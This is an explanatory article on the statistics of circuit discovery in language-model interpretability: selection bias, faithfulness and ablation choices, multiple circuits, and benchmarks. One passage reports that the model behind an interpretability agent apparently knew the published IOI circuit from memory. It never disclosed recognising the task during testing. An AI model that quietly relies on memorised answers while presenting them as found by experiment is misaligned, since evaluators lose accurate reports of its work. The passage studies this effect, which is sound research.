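A measured effect is the true effect plus some error. The parts at the top of a ranking tend to be those whose errors happened to be large and positive, so their measured effects are usually too high. If true effects and errors both follow normal distributions centred on zero, then

expected true effect = measured effect × V / (V + E)

where V is the variance of the true effects and E is the variance of the errors. Suppose the true effects of 1,000 latents on the rate of harmful answers have a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 2. The top latent will typically show an effect of about 7 points. The formula multiplies this by 1/5, so its true effect is probably nearer 1.5 points. Using four times as many prompts would halve the error and raise the multiplier to 1/2.

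Measuring the chosen latent again on fresh prompts removes this bias, because the measurement errors on those prompts did not influence the choice. Guo and colleagues used 7,063 prompts to choose latents and a separate 1,755 to measure every effect. Sets of latents chosen by gradient attribution had larger average ablation effects than sets chosen by correlation or probe weights.

The second set must not be used in any earlier decision. If a researcher measures ten latents on fresh prompts and reports the best of the ten, that figure is again too high. The prompts themselves also have to differ from those used for selection. Li and colleagues used separate batches for selection and evaluation, but with the fixed letter orders both batches contained the same prompts.

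For their fourth arrangement, which put the letters in random order, Li and colleagues could check whether the search itself would produce a strong result by chance. Each pair of prompts had one with 50 Bs and one with 150, and the search looked for heads that accounted for the difference in the model's answer. They randomly swapped the labels "50" and "150" within pairs, then repeated the whole search, from ranking all 384 heads to choosing a final set of up to 12. They did this 99 times. None of the 99 searches matched the original score of 2.69, so

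p = (1 + 0) / (99 + 1) = 0.01

This is the smallest p-value that 99 repeats can give. The test is fairer than comparing the chosen heads with random heads on the prompts used to choose them, because the random heads were not selected by a search. However, it requires 100 full searches, which is practical for a few hundred heads but not for steering with thousands of latents.

### How the selection rule changed the score for SHAP

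How researchers choose which parts to test can also change their verdict on a method. SHAP, a widely used technique, divides a prediction among its inputs based on how much each input adds when combined with different sets of the others. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) trained probes to recognise positive film reviews from SAE latents in GPT-2 small, and used SHAP to score each latent's contribution to each probe's output.

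They then steered GPT-2 with each latent and measured the change in the logit of "wonderful" minus the logit of "awful". The table shows the rank correlation between the SHAP scores and these changes, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. "Importance" compares only the sizes, while "direction" takes the signs into account. One probe was linear and the other was a small neural network.

| Probe and measure | 20 random latents | Top 20 by SHAP | All 116 latents |
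|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, importance | −0.083 | 0.356 | 0.241 |
| Linear, direction | 0.119 | −0.215 | 0.034 |
| Neural network, importance | −0.298 | 0.471 | 0.210 |
| Neural network, direction | 0.003 | −0.220 | −0.005 |

SHAP seemed fairly good at finding important latents when tested on the top 20, but useless or worse when tested on the random 20. Xie and Al-Moubayed warn that choosing the top latents lowers SHAP's score, because latents with similar SHAP values are harder to rank. In their table, only the direction score fell, while the importance scores rose.

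Much of the difference between the columns could be chance, since a correlation based on 20 latents is very uncertain. Across ten random draws of 20 latents, the importance score averaged 0.264 for the linear probe and 0.189 for the neural network. The table's random scores came from the first draw, and both were nearly two standard deviations below these averages. None of the 150 tests from the ten draws was significant after correction.

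Testing all 116 latents avoids chance effects from sampling only some of them. However, the 116 include only those of the dictionary's 32,768 latents that the linear probe used and that were active on at least 5% of reviews. With all 116, the importance score for the linear probe remained significant after correction. The score for the neural network did so only with steering at the last token instead of at every token.

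The number of significant results can mislead too. Four of the eight tests for the linear probe remained significant, but SHAP gives the same values as two other methods when the probe is linear, so three of the four were the same result.

### Testing whole circuits

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) introduced significance tests for complete circuits. Each test starts from a null hypothesis, which researchers keep unless the data contradict it.

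| Test | Null hypothesis | Procedure | To pass, the null must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | On a random prompt, the circuit beats the full model 40 to 60% of the time | Count the prompts on which the circuit does better | kept |
| Independence | With the circuit removed, the rest of the model's scores are unrelated to the full model's scores | Shuffle the full model's scores across prompts and see whether the relationship weakens | kept |
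| Minimality | Removing a given edge matters more than removing an irrelevant edge over 90% of the time | Add random paths to the circuit and remove one of their edges, 1,000 or 10,000 times | kept for every edge |
| Sufficiency | The circuit is more faithful than a random circuit less than 90% of the time | Compare it with 100 random circuits | rejected |
| Partial necessity | Removing the circuit does more damage than removing a random circuit at most 90% of the time | Compare it with 100 random removals | rejected |

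They applied the first three tests to six circuits. Two came from transformers built with Tracr, a tool that turns a written program into a transformer, so the correct circuits were known. The induction and docstring circuits came from small attention-only transformers, and the other two came from GPT-2 small.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracr (both) | pass | pass | pass |
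| Induction | fail | pass | pass |
| Docstring | fail | fail | pass in the main results, fail in the appendix |
| Indirect objects | fail | fail | fail |
| End year of a war | fail | fail | fail |

Of the four discovered circuits, the indirect-object circuit came closest to equivalence with the full model, but it beat the model on only 24% of prompts. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of its edges, and about half of the war circuit's edges, with little effect on faithfulness.

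The discovered circuits did much better on the sufficiency test. The two from GPT-2 small were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. The induction and docstring circuits beat random circuits containing 30% of their models' edges.

Whether a circuit counted as partially necessary depended on which random circuits it was compared with. Removing any of the four discovered circuits did more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size from the rest of the model. This was not always true when the random circuits could include edges from the circuit under test. In both GPT-2 tasks, patching the entire model did less damage than patching the circuit alone, so damage from removal is a poor measure by itself.

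The first three tests are easier to pass when there is less evidence, because a circuit passes if researchers fail to reject the null. The induction dataset had only 40 sequences, so the independence test might have missed a weak relationship. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study this kind of error for the equivalence and independence tests. The Bonferroni correction in the minimality test also helps circuits pass, because it makes an unnecessary edge harder to detect.

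*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes these tests as the closest existing version of the testing it recommends. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) takes up the ideas behind them, aims for provable guarantees, and distinguishes several kinds of minimality. A weak version requires the circuit to have at least one component whose removal breaks it, and a stronger one requires that removing any single component breaks it. Unlike comparing a finished circuit with random ones, the label-swapping test by Li and colleagues accounts for how many circuits the search tried first.

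### What to report

A short protocol covers most of these problems:

1. Before testing, write down the pool of parts, the selection rule, the metric and the pass mark. Label anything added later as exploratory.
2. Report every candidate tried, including failures, and every strength, layer and metric tried for each one. State how many tests the correction covers.
3. Select on one set of prompts and measure the final effects on another that no earlier step used. Report both figures, and count distinct prompts instead of runs.
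4. Put matched random parts through the same tests. If the search adapts to its own results, repeat it with shuffled labels where compute allows.
5. Give effect sizes with confidence intervals, and state whether the intervals reflect variation across prompts, sampled answers or training runs.

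## Testing whether a circuit explains the behaviour

A significance test can show that a circuit is more than a lucky selection, but not that it explains the behaviour. Researchers test whether it does by running the circuit on its own, removing it from the model, and checking whether other circuits would do just as well.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

To run a circuit on its own, researchers give the model the original prompts and replace the value on every edge outside the circuit, often with its value on a counterfactual prompt. Components inside the circuit compute as usual from whatever reaches them. Hanna and colleagues score the result as

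faithfulness = (m − b′) / (b − b′)

where m is the circuit's score on the task metric, b is the full model's score on the original prompts, and b′ is the full model's score on the counterfactual prompts. As a made-up example, suppose the logit difference is 3.5 for the full model, 0.5 on the counterfactual prompts and 2.9 for the circuit. Faithfulness is then (2.9 − 0.5) / (3.5 − 0.5), or 0.8.

Some studies skip the baseline and divide m by b, which would give 0.83 here. "Interpretability in the Wild" did this for the 26-head IOI circuit in GPT-2 small. The circuit had a logit difference of 3.10 against the model's 3.56, so the paper reported that it achieved 87% of the model's performance.

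A score above 1 is no better than a score of 1. *Sparse Transformer* (2026), a study of a small model built for testing interpretability methods, attributes such scores to neurons outside the circuit that mostly suppress the answer. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) reports a set of 189 attention heads that performs better alone than the intact model. Such a circuit leaves out parts that suppress the answer, as the negative name movers do in IOI.

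Because a faithful circuit can still leave out backups, the IOI researchers added a second criterion, *completeness*. A circuit is complete if it continues to behave like the full model when the same parts K are missing from both:

incompleteness = |F(circuit without K) − F(model without K)|

Here F is the average logit difference. Suppose the model has two separate circuits, either of which is enough to produce the behaviour, and the researcher proposes only one. If K is that whole circuit, removing K leaves nothing of the proposed circuit, but the model still works because it has the other one, so the incompleteness is large.

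A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, too many to test. The IOI researchers tried random subsets, whole groups of heads such as the name movers, and a greedy search that built a subset K one head at a time to maximise incompleteness. The random subsets and whole groups gave small incompleteness values. The greedy search found subsets with values of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the model's whole logit difference, so the circuit was far from complete even though it was fairly faithful.

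*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* uses a quicker measure of completeness. It removes the whole circuit once and applies the faithfulness formula to the rest of the model, so a perfect circuit scores 0. In the made-up example, if the model without the circuit had a logit difference of 1.7, the score would be (1.7 − 0.5) / 3, or 0.4. *Sparse Transformer* compared faithfulness and completeness on 16 prompts, using circuits of 20 neurons. Fourteen circuits had a faithfulness of at least 0.95, but ablating the circuit cut the probability of the target token at least fivefold in only 11 cases. In some of the other cases, much of the probability remained, which suggests that the model had another route to the same token.

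*Minimality* requires every part of the circuit to matter, at least when some other parts are missing. This condition allows for backups, which may matter only when the parts they back up are missing. Every head in the IOI circuit passed, though some changed the logit difference by only about 1% of its original value. Shi and colleagues use the word differently in their test, and Makou and colleagues use it for the share of the model's edges that the circuit contains.

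### Zero, mean and resampling ablation

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) compared the methods of seven earlier studies and found that no two matched. Differences included the units ablated, the token positions, the direction of the swap and the replacement value. Small changes in method often led to very different faithfulness scores. Miller and colleagues conclude that the task a circuit has to perform depends on the ablation used to test it.

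An invented example shows why. Suppose a circuit for choosing between two names leaves out heads A and B. Head A has the same output on every prompt in the dataset and makes later layers expect a name. Head B's output is 2 when the answer is the first name and −2 when it is the second. On a prompt where the first name is correct, the ablations replace their outputs as follows:

| Head outside the circuit | Normal output | Zero | Mean | Resampled |
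|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: a name comes next | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| B: first or second name | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 or −2 |

With zero ablation, the circuit has to do the whole task, including predicting that a name comes next. Mean ablation leaves A's signal in place, so it tests only whether the circuit can choose between the names. Resampling also keeps A's signal, but it sometimes supplies B's signal for the wrong name, which the circuit has to outweigh. A circuit could pass one test and fail another without any experimental error, so faithfulness scores are not comparable between studies that used different replacement values.

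Zero ablation can also give later layers inputs they never received during training, so the model can break even if the ablated parts were unimportant. Other replacement values can cause the same problem. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* replaced the outputs of about a thousand heads with values far from their usual ones, and the test could no longer rank sets of heads. It could rank them when the replacement was the mean over matched prompts.

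*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) uses mean ablation because a stricter test, based on the full range of pretraining text, was much harder to pass. The paper acknowledges that averaging can remove variation the model depends on, and reports that mean ablation gives much more complete circuits than activation patching. This is probably because patching between matched prompts leaves whatever the prompts share intact outside the circuit.

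The direction of the swap also matters. If a researcher runs a counterfactual prompt and restores the circuit's original activations, the restored signals also travel along edges outside the circuit. Miller and colleagues point out that running the original prompt and ablating everything outside the circuit confines the signal to the circuit.

A claim that certain edges explain a behaviour needs a test that keeps only those edges. Makou and colleagues tested small circuits for a copying task in five Pythia models. With only the selected edges intact, accuracy ranged from 0.12 to 0.62. When they followed the common practice of keeping every outgoing edge of any component in the circuit, accuracy ranged from 0.51 to 0.99.

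### Ranking circuits of equal size

Researchers often choose the more faithful of two circuits. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether that circuit also reproduces the model's answers better when both circuits are the same size. They measured faithfulness on 100 prompts by the KL divergence between the circuit's output and the full model's. On another 100 prompts, they measured *agreement*, the share of answers that matched the full model's. When the task was to give the end year of a war, they counted valid answers instead. A pair is *misranked* if the circuit with higher faithfulness has lower agreement.

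Measuring agreement also requires running the circuit alone, which Geng and colleagues always did with resampling. Their standard for judging faithfulness scores therefore depends on that one kind of ablation.

They first made pairs without search algorithms, by swapping some parts of published circuits for other parts of the model. On the task of predicting the end year of a war, faithfulness misranked 4.4% of pairs under resampling and 53.4% under zero ablation. Faithfulness under zero ablation was therefore no better than chance at predicting which circuit would do better under resampling. In the pairs it misranked, choosing the more faithful circuit lowered agreement by an average of 25.5 percentage points. This doesn't make the zero-ablation ranking wrong, because the circuit faces a different task under each ablation. Zero ablation did better than mean ablation when Geng and colleagues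 compared the published IOI circuit with edited versions of it, misranking only 3.9% of pairs compared with 33.9%.

They then compared pairs of circuits from four search methods on four tasks: IOI, the end year of a war, Python documentation and acronyms. Both circuits in a pair came from the same method and task. The table shows how often faithfulness misranked the two circuits and, for the misranked pairs, the average agreement lost by choosing the more faithful one.

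| Method | Misranked, resampling | Agreement lost | Misranked, zero ablation | Agreement lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 1.8 points | 44.1% | 4.1 points |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 1.1 points | 37.6% | 1.4 points |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.9 points | 39.9% | 1.4 points |
| Edge-SP (learned mask) | 13.2% | 2.0 points | 42.9% | 11.8 points |

The losses under resampling were small. Geng and colleagues ran each of the 100 test prompts with three sets of replacement activations, so one percentage point is three of 300 answers. Many misranked pairs were therefore close to ties, and some may count as misranked only because 100 prompts give an imprecise measure of agreement. On the war task, EAP-IG's circuits averaged 99.7%, so they differed little. The 24.4% figure does not mean that a quarter of choices between EAP-IG circuits are seriously wrong. Replacing KL divergence with the logit difference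 or a probability difference barely changed the overall rate.

Geng and colleagues think part of the cause is *context distortion*. The components in a circuit normally receive signals from the rest of the model, and ablation replaces those signals. A circuit may score well because it happens to tolerate the replacements. To test this, they selected 100 pairs that had an agreement gap of at least half a point and stayed misranked on new prompts. They then restored some of the replaced signals to their full-model values and recalculated faithfulness.

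Geng and colleagues tried restoring up to 50 sets of signals per pair of circuits and accepted a set only if it also corrected the ranking on held-out prompts. This reversed 96 of the 100 rankings. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the groups of incoming connections was enough. The surrounding signals can therefore determine which circuit looks better. With that many attempts, though, the same search might also reverse some correct rankings, and the restored signals may carry information that the circuit could not have computed itself. Geng and colleagues present the method as a way to diagnose misranking, not as a new faithfulness score. They also note that a circuit can match the model's answers without using the same mechanism.

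### Many circuits for one behaviour

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, used networks small enough to test every possible circuit. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There is more than one way to build XOR from simpler logical steps:

(A or B) and not (A and B)

(A and not B) or (B and not A)

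Méloux and colleagues ran each circuit with the rest of the network removed, and 85 circuits reproduced XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to label each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate that matched its activity. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 valid labellings, for a total of about 45,500 explanations across the 85 circuits.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and searching for neurons that carried out the intermediate steps. A match was perfect if the neurons responded to interventions exactly as the algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm, so this causal test could not identify which algorithm the network used.

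The median number of explanations found by starting from circuits rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. No network had only one explanation. Training a network on more logic gates at once, up to about four, reduced the number of explanations. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

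Some of this variety is probably trivial. The test required only correct answers, so adding a harmless connection to a perfect circuit would produce another perfect circuit. However, Méloux and colleagues report that choosing the simplest circuit did not narrow the explanations to one. It is less clear how far this result applies to language models, which learn many tasks at once. The researchers argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models needs to show why.

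A faithful circuit is therefore evidence that one part of the network can produce the behaviour under a particular ablation. Calling it "the" circuit also requires evidence about alternative circuits. Méloux and colleagues accept that uniqueness may not matter to someone who only wants to predict or control the model. It matters a lot to someone trying to disable a behaviour, because another circuit might then produce it instead.

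Makou and colleagues asked whether such structural differences matter to how the circuits function. Their models had to copy a word that had followed the same five words earlier in the prompt. They ran ACDC on four sets of words, from rare to common, and a mixed set, with three fresh samples of each. This gave 75 circuits across the five Pythia models.

The circuits contained quite different edges. In the largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, only 21 to 27% of edges appeared in all three circuits for the same set of words. Yet across the models, circuits did about as well on one another's samples as on their own. Edges that ACDC had selected for only one set of words were not specialised either. When Makou and colleagues added them to the edges common to all five sets, accuracy on the other sets rose 81 to 97% as much as on the set they were selected for. In the four larger models,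 the edges found for at least three of the five sets accounted for nearly all of the full circuits' performance.

Researchers trained small transformers on two rules to check that these tests could detect separate mechanisms. Depending on the first token, the model had to copy a token from the prompt or recall one from a memorised table. In six of the models, ablation confirmed that the rules relied on different components. Edges found for one rule in those models gave no benefit on the other, so the tests can detect a real difference.

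These results are compatible with those of Méloux and colleagues, since ACDC did return many different circuits for one behaviour. They suggest that much of the difference between the circuits lies in edges that can replace one another. In support of this, removing a circuit while leaving every other edge intact reduced accuracy to zero for 69 of the 75 circuits, and to less than half a percent for the rest. Any alternative therefore needed at least some of the removed edges to do the task, so the circuits probably depend on a common core. However, the circuits were not fully interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits found using common words scored 71.7% on rarer words, while circuits found using rarer words scored 92.1% on common words.

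Researchers can look for a common core by repeating the search on new samples and keeping the edges that appear in most runs. Makou and colleagues found that this also raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points.

### Consistency across prompts and specificity to a task

A circuit can be necessary for a task because every task needs it. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* tests whether this is the case, and whether the same parts are important from one prompt to the next. It covers five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters and six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, IOI, a multiple-choice task about colours, and two sets of science questions.

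For each of 1,000 prompts per task, the study selected the top 10% of units by attribution score. The task's circuit consisted of the units selected for at least half of the prompts. *Reuse* measures consistency as the average share of a prompt's selected units that belong to the task's circuit. The *specificity gap* is the accuracy a task loses when researchers ablate its own circuit, minus the average it loses when they ablate the circuits of the other five tasks. For example, if ablating the addition circuit lowered accuracy on addition by 60 points and ablating the other circuits lowered it by 50 on average, the gap would be 10 points.

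| Units | Attribution method | Median reuse | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLP layers | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Attention heads and MLP layers | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

RelP is similar to EAP-IG but uses a different signal in place of the gradient. With either method, circuits made of heads and MLP layers were consistent but barely specific, while neuron circuits were specific but not consistent. Circuits made of SAE latents, tested only on Gemma-2-2B, gave results much like those for neuron circuits.

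MLP layers explain part of the low specificity. In Llama-3.2-3B, the six tasks' EAP-IG circuits shared 17 components, 14 of them MLP layers. Ablating a whole MLP layer removes many functions at once, so it is likely to damage almost any task. Addition was an exception. Ablating the components found only in its circuit removed 95% of accuracy on addition, but 25% on the other tasks.

The choice of attribution method made a surprisingly large difference. For the same task, the EAP-IG and RelP circuits of heads and MLP layers had an overlap of 0.23, where 1 means identical, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. When two tasks share components, as IOI and Colored Objects did in Merullo and colleagues' study, it is therefore worth checking an unrelated task before concluding that they share a mechanism.

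### A checklist for judging a circuit

Seth and colleagues built six checks into CircuitKIT because a single faithfulness score depends heavily on the ablation. The last column of the table is an inference from the evidence on each search method, not one of their results.

| Check | What to ask | Which circuit is more likely to fail (inference) |
|---|---|---|
| Causal patching | Does the behaviour survive when everything outside the circuit carries counterfactual values? | Hand-picked, because it omits parts that nobody suspected |
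| Ablation faithfulness | Does it survive with zeros or averages outside the circuit? | Hand-picked for the same reason, though a scanned circuit may fail with a value its search did not use |
| Stability | Does a new sample of prompts give the same parts and a similar ranking? | Scanned, since near-equal edges can swap places |
| Robustness | Does the score hold with reworded prompts, an irrelevant extra sentence or a different counterfactual? | Scanned, if the search fitted details of its prompts |
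| Baseline comparison | Does the circuit beat random parts, and the parts with the largest weights, at the same size? | Hand-picked, because a scan has already selected for measured effect |
| Generalisation | Does the circuit work on a related task without a new search? | Either, though parts already known from another task have an advantage |

Stability can't be tested directly for a hand-picked circuit, because the researcher didn't use a sample of prompts to choose its parts. A reasonable substitute is to give a second researcher the same prior knowledge and see whether they choose the same parts.

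None of the six checks removes the circuit from the model, so completeness needs a separate test. A hand-picked circuit is probably more likely to fail that test, because backup components that the researcher didn't suspect remain in the model. A scan that tests one component at a time can miss the same backups.

Specificity needs a separate test, in which the researcher also ablates the circuits of a few unrelated tasks and compares the damage. A scanned circuit of whole heads and MLP layers is probably more likely to fail this test than a hand-picked one, because a scan ranks parts by how much they matter to the task, and general-purpose parts matter to nearly every task. A hand-picked circuit can also fail if the theory behind it describes something the model does on all text, such as attending to the previous token.

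## Comparing search methods against known answers and benchmarks

Researchers compare search methods by running them on the same task and grading what they return, because checks on a single circuit don't show which method to use for the next one. Comparing a method's result with a circuit that people found by hand shows whether the method can reproduce their work. Small transformers built to run a known program show whether a method finds the right parts when the answer is certain, but these models are artificial. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) mostly uses ordinary language models and grades circuits by how well they reproduce the model's behaviour, which doesn't require a known correct circuit.

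### ROC curves and hand-found circuits

Conmy and colleagues treated circuit search as a sorting problem. Each edge is either in the hand-found circuit or outside it, and two rates describe how well a search separates them:

true positive rate = circuit edges returned / all edges in the hand-found circuit

false positive rate = other edges returned / all edges outside it

A looser setting returns more edges, which tends to raise both the true positive rate and the false positive rate. An *ROC curve* plots the first rate against the second over a range of settings. The area under the curve (AUC) is 1 if every circuit edge ranks above every edge outside the circuit, and about 0.5 if the ranking is random. ACDC needs a new search for each point on the curve.

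An ROC curve can make a search look more accurate than it is when the circuit is a small part of the network. The hand-found IOI circuit has 1,041 of the roughly 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small. If a search returns 1,000 edges and 500 of them are in the circuit, its true positive rate is 48% and its false positive rate is only 1.6%, even though half of the returned edges are wrong. The share of returned edges that are correct is therefore also useful to anyone who has to follow up the edges one by one.

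In a 2023 comparison, ACDC had a larger AUC than two older methods on three of five tasks. On Greater-Than, a task about the end year of a war, it selected 68 of 32,000 edges, and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand. The selection included all five types of component in the published circuit, but this result doesn't show how many of the hand-found edges ACDC missed. ACDC also tended to miss the negative name movers on IOI, and Conmy and colleagues expect the same problem with any method that optimises a single metric.

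Another check didn't depend on earlier studies. It used a reset version of a small model trained to continue repeated sequences, which should have had no circuit for that task. All the methods matched the trained model's output more closely than the reset model's. But the two older methods could still find parts that partly reproduced the reset model's output, particularly when they replaced activations with zeros. Those methods may therefore be more likely to report circuits that don't exist.

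### Newer comparisons on the same circuit

Seth and colleagues used CircuitKIT to run six methods on IOI in GPT-2 small, and compared each method's 15 highest-ranked components with 15 heads from the published circuit. The six include EAP-GP, a version of EAP-IG that adapts the path between the two prompts; IBCircuit, which learns a mask from the original prompts alone; and CD-T, which tracks the relevant part of each activation forward through the model. The last row of the table gives the expected result of picking 15 components at random from the model's 144 heads and 12 MLP layers.

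| Method | Published heads in the top 15 | Recall | Causal patching score | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 9 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 66 seconds |
| EAP-IG | 9 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 87 seconds |
| EAP-GP | 10 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 140 seconds |
| IBCircuit | 5 | 0.33 | 0.49 | 63 seconds |
| ACDC | 2 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 3,322 seconds |
| CD-T | 0 | 0.00 | 0.89 | 25 seconds |
| Random choice | 1.4 | 0.10 | – | – |

The EAP methods found about six times as many published heads as a random choice would, while ACDC did little better than chance. This is surprising, because all nine heads ACDC returned in Conmy and colleagues' own experiment were in the published circuit. Seth and colleagues attribute the poor result to how CircuitKIT converted ACDC's output, which is however many edges pass a threshold, into a fixed number of components. ACDC's top 15 also included every head in layer 10, which looks more like an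 artefact than a finding about the model. The result is a reason to be cautious about using ACDC in this way, but it is not good evidence that ACDC's search fails.

CD-T's recall of zero is also hard to interpret. Of its top 15 components, 12 were MLP layers, which the IOI researchers had left out of their search, so at most three could have matched the published heads. Its circuit still reproduced most of the behaviour. CD-T may have found another valid description of the same computation, or the published heads may have ranked just below the top 15.

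In *S3martCirc*, Zheng, He and colleagues (2026) present a method that learns which components matter while sorting them into two roles. "Passthrough" components leave the similarities between tokens mostly unchanged, and "functional" components alter them. The researchers tested each method by removing its selected components from GPT-2 and measuring how much accuracy fell, averaged over three runs.

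| Method | Components removed, IOI | Accuracy lost, IOI | Accuracy lost, acronyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| S3martCirc | 76 | 96% | 98% |
| Activation patching | 39 | 71% | 55% |
| Attribution patching | 48 | 13% | 0.2% |
| Attribution patching with integrated gradients | 38 | 0.2% | 2% |
| Edge pruning, adapted to components | 38 | 0% | 0% |
| Random choice | 77 | 0% | 0% |

Removing the components S3martCirc selected did the most damage, but it selected about twice as many as activation patching did. Activation patching's results also varied a lot between runs. The number of components removed can't fully explain the damage, since removing 77 random components did no harm. A test on unrelated tasks would show whether S3martCirc selects components the model needs for all tasks.

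S3martCirc recovered about as much of the published IOI circuit as activation patching did, and more than the other methods. On the acronym task, it found four of the eight published heads. Zheng and colleagues also varied two of their method's settings and measured how much of the IOI circuit it recovered. If they used those results to choose the final settings, the published circuit was no longer an independent test of the method.

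Attribution patching did well in CircuitKIT but badly in Zheng and colleagues' test, on the same task and model. One likely reason is that CircuitKIT ranked only 156 heads and MLP layers, while Zheng and colleagues ranked heads together with tens of thousands of individual neurons, which could easily push heads down the list. Recall therefore depends on the units searched as well as the method.

### Why agreement with people is a limited test

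When a scan is scored against a hand-found circuit, any part it finds that people overlooked counts as an error. Heads that ACDC returned but the IOI study had not reported lowered ACDC's score, whether or not the model used them. The comparison can test whether a scan reproduces what people found, but not whether it found something better.

The published circuits aren't fully independent of the scans either. The IOI researchers found most of their heads by patching and ranking, so a method that also ranks by patching has an advantage. It may miss the same backup heads and still get a perfect score. Conmy and colleagues acknowledge that published circuits probably include unnecessary edges and omit important ones.

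Hand-found circuits are still useful for testing. The IOI researchers ran several experiments on their main heads, so if a new method finds none of them, that failure needs an explanation. It makes sense to investigate each disagreement before counting it against the scan, for example by ablating the extra heads the scan found.

### Comparing agents with published explanations

Researchers face the same difficulty when they grade explanations, as Haklay and colleagues did in their study of interpretability agents. The study used six published circuits, ranging from 8 heads for acronyms to 64 heads for tracking which object is in which box. GPT-5 judged each explanation by matching it to one of the roles in the circuit's original paper.

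The agent did only about as well as a single request that included ready-made results, but this may understate its advantage, because the judge received only the final explanation. The agent often wrote new prompts to test whether its hypothesis held more widely, which the single request could not do. Matching was also an easy test in some cases. Greater-Than had only two published roles, so a guess would be right about half the time.

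Some disagreements came from the published explanations. In one case, Haklay and colleagues rechecked the "previous-token" label in Pythia after the agent's experiments did not consistently support it. Several heads in the box-tracking circuit also did not consistently behave as the original paper had described. Grading an agent on its agreement with the published explanations would penalise it for noticing these inconsistencies.

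Another problem is that the model may already know the published answer. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.1, the model behind the agent, about the IOI circuit, it listed the heads by layer and number and gave their roles without running any experiments. GPT-5 also recalled parts of the published work. During the tests, Claude never mentioned recognising the task, and most of its explanations used different terms from the paper's, so a reader would probably not have noticed.

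To test how much the agent relied on memory, the researchers mixed its experimental results with shuffled ones. The explanations got much worse once shuffled results made up more than about 70% of the mixture, so memory alone can't account for the agent's performance. Smaller proportions had little effect, perhaps because the agent fell back on memory or because it could still see the pattern in the data.

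Haklay and colleagues propose an evaluation that doesn't need a published answer. If two heads do the same job, giving one of them the other's weights should barely change the model's output. They swapped the weights that control where a head attends, then separately the weights that control what it copies, and averaged the two changes in output to get a distance between the heads. A good grouping puts heads close to others in their own group and far from the rest:

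score for one head = (b − a) / the larger of a and b

Here a is the head's average distance to the rest of its group and b is its average distance to the nearest other group. Scores run from −1 to 1. The table gives the average over all heads, and the agent's column also averages over repeated runs.

| Task | Random groups | Published groups | Agent's groups | Single request's groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
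| IOI, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| IOI, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Colored Objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Box tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

Published groups scored well above random ones on every task, which suggests that the scores are meaningful. Groupings with higher scores also tended to agree more with the published ones, except for IOI in Pythia-160M, where score and agreement were almost unrelated. However, this test would not reveal a wrong description of a group of similar heads. A swap might also fail between two heads in distant layers that do the same job, because their inputs are arranged differently. Haklay and colleagues present the measure as a proof of concept.

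### Transformers built to contain a known circuit

Tracr works out a transformer's weights directly from a written program, without any training, so researchers know which component carries out each step.

One of the two Tracr models in Conmy and colleagues' tests calculates the share of tokens so far that are "x". For the input a, x, b, x, an MLP layer first marks each "x" as 1 and every other token as 0, giving 0, 1, 0, 1. An attention head then averages the marks up to each position, giving 0, 0.5, 0.33 and 0.5. The correct circuit runs from the tokens through that MLP layer and that head to the output, and any other search result is wrong.

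Tracr models are much tidier than trained ones. Each variable has its own place in the residual stream, most weights are zero, and components outside the program do nothing. Zero therefore naturally represents a missing signal, which probably helps explain why ACDC worked well with zeroing on these models. Zeroing is cruder in a trained model, so the setting that works better on Tracr may not work better elsewhere.

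InterpBench is a collection of transformers whose weights are trained to implement a known circuit. The training procedure swaps the value of one step in the program, such as the list of marks, between runs on two inputs. It makes the same swap in the network component assigned to that step and penalises the network if its output differs from the program's. It also penalises the network if swapping a component outside the circuit changes the output. These weights look more like those of an ordinary model.

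The extra penalty also removes much of the difficulty of real searches. Backup heads and components that serve several tasks are common in language models, but training makes everything outside an InterpBench model's circuit irrelevant. A method that fails on such a model has a serious problem, but success is only weak evidence that it will work on a large language model. Researchers can make the test harder by building in a particular difficulty, such as the two interchangeable heads that Conmy and colleagues used.

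### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

MIB grades circuits in four models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1-8B. The tasks are IOI, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and grade-school science questions from the ARC dataset. MIB leaves out any model-task pair with accuracy below 75%.

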